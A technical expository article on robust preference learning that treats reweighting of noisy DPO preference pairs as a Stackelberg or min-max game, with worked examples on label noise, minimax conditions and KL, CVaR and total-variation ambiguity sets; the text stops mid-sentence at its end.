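# Adversarial data weighting in preference learning as a Stackelberg game, and when it converges

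## Noisy preference pairs and how weights enter training

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and label the better one, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the other. Many of these labels are wrong. Some methods treat this stage as a game in which one player adjusts the model and an adversary changes how much each comparison counts, or how good its responses appear, to increase the model's loss. The game is a Stackelberg game if one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. It is unclear whether emphasizing the hardest comparisons helps when some are hard only because their labels are wrong, and whether the two players' adjustments ever converge.

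### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, a labelled winner $y_w$ and a labelled loser $y_l$. The standard account of how such labels arise is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

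$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and when the rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward response is preferred 88% of the time. So some labels will go against the rewards (12% at a difference of 2) even if no one makes a mistake in the ordinary sense.

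The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the language model, here called the policy, to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

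$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the margin:

$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

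Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that raises the winner's log-probability by 12 and lowers the loser's by 8 has a margin of 2. If training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and every loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Swapping the labels turns $m$ into $-m$. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, a wrong label on a pair that the policy orders correctly with margin 5 adds 5 to the loss.

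The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly. The factor is close to 0 when the policy firmly agrees with the label, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 1 when the policy firmly disagrees. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage and report that the model can degenerate without it. When labels are correct, the factor concentrates training on what the policy has not yet learned, but a wrong label pulls harder as the policy gets better at ranking the pair correctly.

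### Three things that look like a wrong label

How much harm this does depends on how the labels came to be wrong. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, supply a notation that makes the differences easy to see. Take two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a clean label favours $y_a$, and $q$ the probability that the label in the dataset does. Write $u$ for the margin of $y_a$ over $y_b$. The expected DPO loss on this pair is $q\,\ell(u) + (1-q)\,\ell(-u)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u) = q$, that is,

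$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where clean labels would have given $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If errors turn a true preference for $y_a$ into a label for $y_b$ with probability $\varepsilon_0$, and the reverse with probability $\varepsilon_1$, then $q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$.

A random flip has $\varepsilon_0 = \varepsilon_1$ and doesn't depend on what the responses contain. Accidental clicks produce this kind of noise, and so, roughly, do crowdworkers who don't read the responses. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a flip rate of 20%, $q$ is 0.74 and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The policy becomes less confident but still ranks the responses correctly, as it will for any flip rate below one half. Experimenters like random flips because they can add them themselves and know which labels are wrong. The experiments in *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting labels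 during training, are typical. They swap winner and loser independently in 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs.

A systematic bias depends on the content. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors such as longer answers that look more helpful, fluent wrong answers that win over correct ones, and annotators whose standards drift over time. Suppose that $y_a$ is short and better and $y_b$ is padded. Labellers who should choose $y_a$ choose $y_b$ 60% of the time because of the padding, while those who should choose $y_b$ choose $y_a$ only 5% of the time. With $\eta = 0.9$ again, $q$ is 0.365 and the best margin is −0.55. The policy therefore learns the wrong order, and more data from the same labellers makes its estimate of this margin more precise without correcting the order.

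People really do differ on some pairs, where $\eta$ itself is near one half and nobody has made an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets of human preferences. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, it found annotators on opposite sides in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of these disagreements involved things such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one example, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Plain errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. A majority vote hides these disagreements, and the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as decisively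 when annotators were split as when they agreed. The right margin for a split pair is near zero, so changing its label does not help.

The boundaries are less clear in practice, since some people rate nearly the same item differently each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same annotator had given to near-identical items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, 19.9% of these repeats differed by 15 points or more, and in PluriHarms, with a looser standard of similarity, 35.7% did. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency is not just random flips and does not cancel out when ratings are averaged over annotators. These are ratings of single items,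 though, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier.

Language models used as labellers introduce a different mix of noise from human annotators. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may be more accurate, or they may share the same biases, and agreement alone doesn't show which. Bias is a greater danger when a model ranks its own outputs and then trains on the ranking. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that biased labels can then compound from round to round.

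Some preference labels are clearly wrong. *RE-PO* (2025), another method that discounts doubtful labels, found one in the mistral-instruct-ultrafeedback dataset, where a prompt asks for only a single integer between 1 and 14. The response labelled as the winner gives the correct integer but then adds a long series of invented problems and solutions, several of them false. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 0.037.

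### How many labels are wrong

There is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct, so every published noise rate is an estimate based on a proxy. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, acknowledges this lack of ground truth and therefore judges a cleaning method by the models trained on its output.

The most recent estimates come from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback (a large dataset of responses scored by GPT-4), 38.97% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness) and 47.77% of SHP. These are suspected errors that no one has checked by hand. The two highest figures call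 for particular caution because Pan and colleagues label single responses instead of pairs, and a good response that lost to a better one may well look mislabelled on its own. The low figures may be too low, since a classifier can easily learn a bias that runs consistently through a dataset, and Cleanlab would then not flag the biased labels.

Other proxies give quite different numbers for the same data. For UltraFeedback, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independently trained reward model agreed with about 75% of the orderings, and cites human agreement of 59–68%, whereas Cleanlab marked 6% of labels as suspect. For HH-RLHF, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models. The models' average score put the labelled loser ahead in about 25% of the pairs, even though they had trained on those labels. The researchers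 then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals in 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the original label, and in 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. Flipping the labels in the most suspect fifth of the training data improved the reward model. These checks are better evidence of mislabelling than disagreement alone, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias towards long answers.

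OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a figure Wang and colleagues cite, but this does not directly give their error rate. If every disagreement came from independent random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, agreement would be $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, and 72.6% would imply an $\varepsilon$ of about 16%. If much of the disagreement is a matter of taste, the true error rate is lower; if the labellers share a bias, it is higher. The 5 to 30% noise that experimenters inject is therefore a plausible amount, but it is much more doubtful that real errors are independent flips.

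### What a weight does

Ordinary DPO gives each of $n$ pairs the same say, $1/n$. The weighted version gives pair $i$ a weight $w_i \ge 0$, with all the weights summing to one, and minimises

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(m_i).$$

The weight multiplies the pair's gradient, so the gradient's scaling factor becomes $w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$. A weight of zero removes the pair from training, and a weight of $2/n$ has the same effect as including the pair twice at the uniform weight of $1/n$.

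Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, they form a probability distribution over the pairs. $L_w$ is the expected loss when pair $i$ is drawn with probability $w_i$, and a training run could implement the weights by sampling pairs with those probabilities. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) treat the dataset as a distribution with mass $1/n$ on each pair and ask how large the expected loss could become under nearby distributions. An adversary that sets the weights chooses one of those distributions, but only over pairs already in the dataset, so it cannot add a pair or reverse a label.

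There is a limit to what weights achieve on a single pair. Suppose the same two responses turn up many times, sometimes with one label and sometimes with the other, and that labels for $y_a$ get weight $g^+$ and labels for $y_b$ get $g^-$. Qu and colleagues show that the best margin is then

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

Weighting a pair more heavily regardless of its label does not change the margin that minimizes its loss, because the equal weights cancel. In the example of the padded answer, labels for the better response would need nearly 16 times the weight of the others to restore the clean margin of 2.20. Most pairs in real datasets appear only once, with one label, so the loss on each keeps falling as its margin grows, whatever its weight. Weights still matter because all the pairs share one set of parameters. When two pairs pull the policy in conflicting directions,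 their weights help determine which one the policy fits better.

### Five pairs

Suppose five preference pairs have margins 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −2. The first four labels are correct. The fifth label marks the worse response as preferred, while the policy prefers the better one.

| Pair | Margin $m$ | Loss $\ell(m)$ | Pull $\sigma(-m)$ | Share of total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 6% |
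| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 18% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 23% |
| 5 (mislabelled) | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 41% |

With equal weights of 0.2, the mean loss is 0.747, and the wrong label in the fifth pair accounts for 57% of the loss and 41% of the pull. Its share of the pull is smaller because the pull can never exceed 1, while the loss keeps growing as the margin falls. Doubling the fifth pair's weight to 0.4 and cutting the others to 0.15 raises the weighted loss to 1.092 and the wrong label's share of the pull to 65%. Deleting the pair and giving the others 0.25 each lowers the loss to 0.402. An adversary who wants a high loss will therefore move weight towards the fifth pair, as far as the game allows.

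If the fifth label were correct and the policy wrong, every number in the table would be the same, but extra weight on that pair would help correct the policy. A weighting rule based only on margins therefore can't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the policy.

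## Leader, follower and the order of play

The harm an adversary can do to the policy by setting the weights depends on who moves first. If the adversary does, the policy only has to do well under the weighting already in place. Otherwise, it has to do tolerably well under every weighting the adversary might choose.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Suppose one player chooses $x$ from a set $X$ to minimize $f(x,y)$, and another chooses $y$ from a set $Y$ to maximize it. The game is zero-sum because one player's loss is the other's gain. In data weighting, $x$ is the policy's parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the data weights $w$, and $f$ is the weighted loss $L_w(\theta)$.

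Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a Nash equilibrium as a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*).$$

Neither player gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with $x$ leading, the condition is

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le \max_{y' \in Y} f(x, y').$$

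The left half is unchanged, so $y^*$ is still a best reply to $x^*$. In the right half, the follower can change its reply if the leader picks a different $x$. Therefore $x^*$ minimizes the worst-case loss $\max_y f(x,y)$, but it need not be the best choice against $y^*$. Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game also meets the Stackelberg condition, because $f(x,y^*)$ cannot exceed $\max_{y'} f(x,y')$. However, a point that meets the Stackelberg condition need not be a Nash equilibrium.

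In the game with loss $f(x,y) = (x-y)^2$, the minimizer chooses $x$ and the maximizer chooses $y$, both from $[0,1]$. If the minimizer moves first, the maximizer replies with the endpoint farther from $x$, so the loss is $\max(x, 1-x)^2$. The minimizer's best choice is then $x = 1/2$, which gives a loss of 1/4. If the minimizer moves second, it copies $y$ and the loss is 0. The game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because the maximizer can gain by changing $y$ whenever $x = y$, and the minimizer can gain by changing $x$ whenever $x \ne y$.

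A Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, exists whenever $f$ is continuous and both sets are compact (closed and bounded), as Jin and colleagues show. Even this mild condition may not hold for language models, because a network's parameters have no built-in bound. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so a training run may approach the best worst-case loss without ever reaching it.

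### When the order makes no difference

If neither player's options depend on the other's choice, moving second never hurts:

$$\max_{y} \min_{x} f(x,y) \;\le\; \min_{x} \max_{y} f(x,y).$$

The minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved in 1928 and Sion generalized in 1958, gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. Both sets must be convex and at least one of them compact. The function must be continuous, convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$, and concave in $y$ for every fixed $x$. (With only one compact set, "min" or "max" on the other side may have to mean a limit that no choice attains.)

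The example $(x-y)^2$ breaks one of these premises, because it is convex in $y$ where it should be concave. There is a simple repair. Instead of picking a point, let the maximizer put weight $w$ on the point 1 and weight $1-w$ on the point 0, so that the loss becomes

$$w(1-x)^2 + (1-w)x^2.$$

In a small example of data weighting, the model is a single number $x$, the loss is squared error, and $w$ sets the weights on two data points. If the minimizer leads, it picks $x = 1/2$, and the loss is 1/4 for every $w$. If the maximizer leads, the minimizer's best reply is $x = w$, which gives a loss of $w(1-w)$. The maximizer therefore picks $w = 1/2$, and the loss is again 1/4.

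The same reasoning applies to the adversary in preference learning. The weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(m_i)$ is linear in the weights, and therefore concave in them. The set of all non-negative weights that sum to one is convex and compact. The theorem's premises about the adversary therefore hold for any policy, and only its premises about the policy can fail.

The order of play makes no difference for a log-linear policy, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))$ for some fixed features $\phi$, because the DPO loss is then convex in $\theta$. The loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is convex in the margin $m$, and $m$ is linear in $\theta$ because the normalizing constants of the two responses cancel.

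For a neural policy, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, because the log-probabilities are not linear in them. Take a toy network with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, whose margin on some pair is the product $uv$. The settings $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex in $u$ and $v$.

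To see how this opens a gap between the two orders, shrink the policy's options to two settings and the data to two preference pairs:

| Setting | Margins on pairs 1 and 2 | Loss on pair 1 | Loss on pair 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and −1 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| B | −2 and 2 | 2.127 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

If the policy leads, it should choose A. The adversary then puts all the weight on pair 2, and the loss is 1.313. If the adversary leads, it does best with 37% of the weight on pair 1 and 63% on pair 2, which gives A and B the same loss of 0.872. Moving second therefore lowers the policy's loss by 0.44. A leading policy could also reach an expected loss of 0.872 if it could draw A with probability 0.63 and B otherwise, but a training run normally ends with a single set of parameters.

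Such a gap can exist when the problem is non-convex, but it doesn't have to. If a large network can give every training pair a big positive margin at once, including the mislabeled pairs, the loss is close to zero whichever player moves first. The order matters when fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, either because the network can't fit them all or because training stops before it does.

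The theorem also assumes that each player's options stay the same whatever the other does. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives an example in which $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1,1]$ and must satisfy $x + y \le 0$, and the loss is $x^2 + y + 1$. The loss is convex in $x$ and linear in $y$, yet it comes to 3/4 when the minimizer leads (at $x = 1/2$, $y = -1/2$) and 3 when the maximizer leads (at $x = -1$, $y = 1$). The minimizer is better off moving first here because the leader's choice restricts the follower's. The assumption holds when the adversary picks from a fixed set of weights, but it fails in the game of Chu and colleagues, where the adversary picks from distributions close to the policy's own margins, which change with the policy.

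### Who leads, and what each player wants

Methods that go by the name of Stackelberg games differ in who commits first and in how the two objectives relate.

| Leader | Follower | Objectives | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Data weights | Opposite | Zero-sum robust training |
| Data weights | Policy | Different | Bilevel optimization |
| Sampling weights over prompts | Several language models | Different | Adaptive choice of prompts |
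| Reward designer | Policy | Different | Bilevel reward design |
| Policy | Reward model | Different | Bilevel RLHF |

With the policy leading against hostile weights, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in W} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(m_i(\theta)),$$

where $W$ contains the weightings the adversary may use. This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the practice of minimizing the largest expected loss over a collection of data distributions. If $W$ contains every possible weighting, the adversary puts everything on the pair with the highest loss. Useful versions limit the adversary. Suppose that no pair in the five-pair example may carry more than 0.25. The adversary then drops the easiest pair, whose label is correct, and gives 0.25 to each of the others, for a loss of 0.902.

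The order of play in this problem implies something about where the trouble comes from. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, point out that the adversary in DRO acts after the decision. It represents a deployment environment that differs from the training data, or the sampling error in a finite dataset. Corrupted data are another matter, because the corruption happens before the statistician decides anything. The statistician moves last and can try to undo it, which leads to a problem with two minimizations:

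$$\min_\theta \min_{w \in W} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(m_i(\theta)).$$

Both players now minimize the same loss, so it doesn't matter who leads. Under the same cap of 0.25, the weights that minimize the loss give the mislabelled fifth pair zero weight, and the loss falls to 0.402. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) makes the same distinction between the two problems, based on when the attack happens. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, the optimistic version reproduces many classical estimators for handling outliers.

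Wrong preference labels are in the dataset before training starts, so by this account they are contamination, and an adversary who moves after the policy represents a different danger. This is a reason to doubt that the adversarial game, where weights are chosen to raise the policy's loss, suits label noise. It doesn't show that the cooperative game, where weights are chosen to lower that loss, works, because those weights will delete a correct pair that the policy gets wrong as readily as a mislabeled one.

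When the weights lead and success depends on some separate objective, the game is no longer zero-sum. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, illustrate this kind of game with a shop. The shop sets a price $p$ for a good that costs it 1 per unit. A buyer who values $x$ units at $\sqrt{x}$ replies by buying $1/(4p^2)$ units, which leaves the shop a profit of

$$\frac{1}{4p} - \frac{1}{4p^2}.$$

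The shop's profit is highest at $p = 2$, where the buyer takes 1/16 of a unit. If the buyer's quantity were fixed at 1/16, the shop would earn more at any higher price. A price of 2 is best only because the buyer would react to a price change, so it is a Stackelberg choice that fails the Nash condition.

In data weighting, the corresponding problem is

$$\min_{w} F(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_\theta L_w(\theta),$$

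and $F$ might be the loss on a small set of trusted pairs, as in methods that learn to discount wrong labels. This is bilevel optimization, one optimization problem with the solution of another as its constraint. Such problems are awkward even when both players are simple. The shop's profit is not concave in the price, and Roth and colleagues get round this by rewriting it as a function of the quantity sold, $\sqrt{x}/2 - x$, which is concave. Their general method requires the follower's objective to be linear in the leader's choice, and the weighted loss does have that property. It also requires the follower's objective to be strongly concave in the follower's own choice (strongly convex for a loss), and the leader's objective to be concave (convex for a loss) as a function of that same choice. A neural policy provides neither.

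If several policies minimize $L_w$ equally well, the choice among them matters to the leader unless the game is zero-sum, in which case they all give it the same loss. Goktas and Greenwald mention the two standard conventions for breaking ties: in the leader's favour (a strong Stackelberg equilibrium) or against it (a weak one). Large networks can often fit the same weighted data in many ways, so there may be no single best reply to judge on the trusted pairs.

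In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, September 2026), the leader sets weights over prompts, and so decides which preference pairs are created. The method trains a pool of four to nine language models together over eight rounds. In each round, the leader draws prompts for 64 duels. Two models answer each prompt and the remaining models score both answers from 1 to 10, with scores from higher-reputation judges counting for more. If the two answers score differently, they form a preference pair, and every model in the pool trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. A variant trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and uses the judges' scores as rewards.

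The leader runs EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may drift. It keeps a positive number $v_k$ for each of $K = 64$ prompts and draws prompt $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}, \qquad \gamma = 0.2,$$

so no prompt's chance falls below about 0.3%. After a duel on prompt $k$, $\log v_k$ rises by $r_k/(K p_k)$. Dividing by $p_k$ makes up for the fact that likely prompts come up more often. The payoff $r_k$ lies between 0 and 1. Difficulty counts for 30% of it, and the other 70% depends on how close the gap between the two scores is to a target, which shrinks over training from 0.6 to 0.15 of the scale. The leader is therefore no adversary. It earns more from prompts that are hard but still separate the models.

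The evidence that a learned leader helps is weak. Hahn and colleagues compare their method with Sparta Alignment, which is similar but draws prompts uniformly and trains with DPO. Over twelve benchmarks, the GRPO variant's average scores in three pools of models are 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2% higher than Sparta's. But this variant differs from Sparta in its training method as well as its leader, so the DPO variant is the closer match. It scores 0.548 against Sparta's 0.524 in the first pool, 0.540 against 0.533 in the second, and 0.576 against 0.579 in the third. Even these differences don't isolate the leader's effect, because the new method also changes how it pairs opponents. On mathematics prompts in the first pool, the leader's weights stayed nearly uniform for the first five of the eight rounds, and the five most heavily weighted prompts ended at about 1.6 times the uniform weight.

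This leader also probably doesn't lead in the full Stackelberg sense. Hahn and colleagues describe their equilibrium as a point where the leader can't improve its prompts given the models' behaviour, and the models can't improve given the prompts, which is the Nash condition. A Stackelberg leader would predict how training on a prompt will change the models and choose prompts accordingly. EXP3 commits first within each round, but it bases its choice only on the rewards from past prompts, not on how the models will respond.

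Other games replace the data weights with a reward model. In STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024), the policy leads and the reward model follows. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They prove that a designer limited to rewards between 0 and $B$ should give $B$ to every response whose true reward is above a threshold that depends on the prompt, and 0 to every response below it. Other games are between two policies. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), for example, the follower sees the leader's response and tries to improve on it.

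### What "Stackelberg" adds to "min-max"

When the policy leads and the weights have the opposite objective, the Stackelberg game has the same formula as robust optimization, which here means minimizing the worst-case loss over a set of weights. Goktas and Greenwald trace such games to Abraham Wald's 1945 work and observe that a variant of his model is the main paradigm of robust optimization.

Some authors would not call this a Stackelberg game. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) notes that games with a convex-concave objective and independent, convex sets of options have traditionally been called simultaneous-move games. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) likewise treats a game as an ordinary min-max game, with a Nash equilibrium, if every combination of choices is allowed. By that standard, training a log-linear policy against a fixed convex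 set of weights is a simultaneous-move game.

For a neural policy, calling the game Stackelberg does determine which solution to look for. Jin and colleagues argue that most machine-learning applications are sequential and that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for them, and *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) takes the same view. In the two-setting example, setting A with all the weight on pair 2 is the Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because B would do far better against those weights (0.127 instead of 1.313). If each player keeps replying to the other's latest move, the policy switches to B, the weights move to pair 1, the policy goes back to A, the weights return to pair 2, and the cycle repeats forever. A nested procedure works out the adversary's reply to each setting before comparing the settings, and it stops at A.

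Checking every setting is impossible for a real network, and Jin and colleagues note that finding a global Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in general. A single step is easier. A change in $\theta$ affects the worst-case loss directly, and also indirectly through the adversary's changed reply. The indirect effect vanishes to first order, because the weights are already at their best reply and a small permitted shift gains the adversary nothing. This is Danskin's theorem. If $W$ is fixed and the best reply $w^*(\theta)$ is unique, it gives

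$$\nabla_\theta \Big[\max_{w \in W} L_w(\theta)\Big] = \nabla_\theta L_w(\theta)\Big|_{w = w^*(\theta)}.$$

In adversarial weighting, the policy takes an ordinary gradient step on the reweighted loss, with the weights computed just beforehand and held fixed. In bilevel weighting, the players' objectives differ, so the indirect effect remains and the leader has to estimate how the whole trained policy would shift if one weight changed. This takes far more computation than finding a set of worst-case weights.

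## What the adversary may change

The worst-case weights depend on which data distributions the adversary may choose from. The collection of permitted distributions is the ambiguity set, and most methods define it by distance from the observed data. If $\hat P$ is the distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each preference pair, the set is

$$\mathcal{P}(\rho) = \{P : D(P, \hat P) \le \rho\},$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and the radius $\rho$ limits that difference. At radius zero the adversary has no choice and the game reduces to ordinary DPO. A larger radius never lowers the worst-case loss, since the adversary keeps all its earlier options.

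The choice of $D$ matters at least as much as the radius, because it determines whether the adversary can only change how much each pair counts or can also alter the pairs.

### Exponential weights

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the data weights from equal weights is $\sum_i w_i \log(n w_i)$. It is zero when all weights are equal and $\log n$ when one pair has all the weight. For five pairs, $\log n$ is 1.609.

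The best reply is easiest to derive if the adversary pays for divergence at a fixed price $\tau$ instead of facing a hard limit. It then maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i - \tau \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i).$$

With a multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that the weights sum to one, setting the derivative to zero gives $\ell_i - \tau(\log(n w_i) + 1) - \mu = 0$, and therefore

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

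The penalty coefficient $\tau$ is usually called the temperature. A low temperature penalizes divergence only lightly, so the weight concentrates on the pairs with the highest loss, while a high temperature keeps the weights nearly equal. A hard limit on the divergence leads to the same formula, with $\tau$ set so that the divergence equals the limit.

At temperature 1, the five pairs from the earlier example get weights of 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.58, with the largest weight on the mislabelled fifth pair. The weighted loss rises from 0.747 to 1.418. These weights have a divergence of 0.354, so an adversary with a radius of 0.354 would choose them too. Halving the temperature raises the fifth pair's weight to 0.88.

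At temperature 1, the adversary weights each pair in proportion to the exponential of its DPO loss, $\exp(\ell(m)) = 1 + e^{-m}$. Multiplying this weight by the pull $\sigma(-m)$ gives a product proportional to $e^{-m}$. Ordinary DPO caps the pull at 1, but under these weights each further unit of disagreement multiplies a pair's pull relative to the others by $e$, about 2.7. The fifth pair's share of the total pull rises from 41% to 78%.

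Xu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called KLDPO. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{P:\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell],$$

but the algorithm fixes a temperature in place of the radius. At each step it computes the DPO loss of every pair in the batch, turns the losses into exponential weights, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The formula also subtracts the mean loss before exponentiating, which makes no difference once the weights are scaled to sum to one. When several processors share a batch, each sees only a few pairs, and weights based on so few losses would be very noisy. The processors therefore exchange their losses first.

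With a fixed temperature, the corresponding radius changes during training. At the start every loss is 0.693, so any temperature gives equal weights. The radius grows as the losses spread out, and shrinks again if the policy later fits all the pairs about equally well.

The effect of a temperature also depends on how far apart the losses are. In their experiments with Llama models, Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1. At that $\beta$, raising the winner's log-probability by 12 and lowering the loser's by 8 produces a margin of only 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. At temperature 0.1, a pair still at margin zero would have 2.6 times the weight of this one. At temperature 0.005, it would have about 180 million times the weight, and KLDPO would in effect train only on the hardest pair in each batch. The real runs could have been in either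 regime, depending on how far their margins had spread.

### Capped weights and total variation

A cap on each weight is a simpler restriction. If no pair may have more than $1/(\alpha n)$, the adversary gives the full cap to the pair with the highest loss, then to the next, until no weight is left. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs share the weight equally and the rest get nothing. (If $\alpha n$ isn't a whole number, the last pair gets what remains.) The resulting loss is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha = 0.4$ and the five pairs, the cap is 0.5, so the fourth and fifth pairs get 0.5 each and the loss is $(0.693 + 2.127)/2 = 1.41$.

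The same quantity has a formula without an adversary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_c \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i - c,\, 0) \Big\}.$$

The best $c$ is a threshold that separates the worst fraction from the rest. In the example, any $c$ between 0.474 and 0.693 gives 1.41. A trainer can minimize over the policy and this one extra number together, without an inner maximization. The KL set has a similar formula, $\min_{\tau} \{\tau\rho + \tau \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(\ell_i/\tau)\}$, where the extra number is the temperature $\tau$.

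Total variation measures how much weight has moved from some pairs to others, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - 1/n|$. An adversary with radius $\rho$ takes that much weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and puts all of it on the single pair with the highest. At radius 0.2, it empties the first of the five pairs and doubles the weight of the fifth to 0.4, for a loss of 1.147. The worst case is

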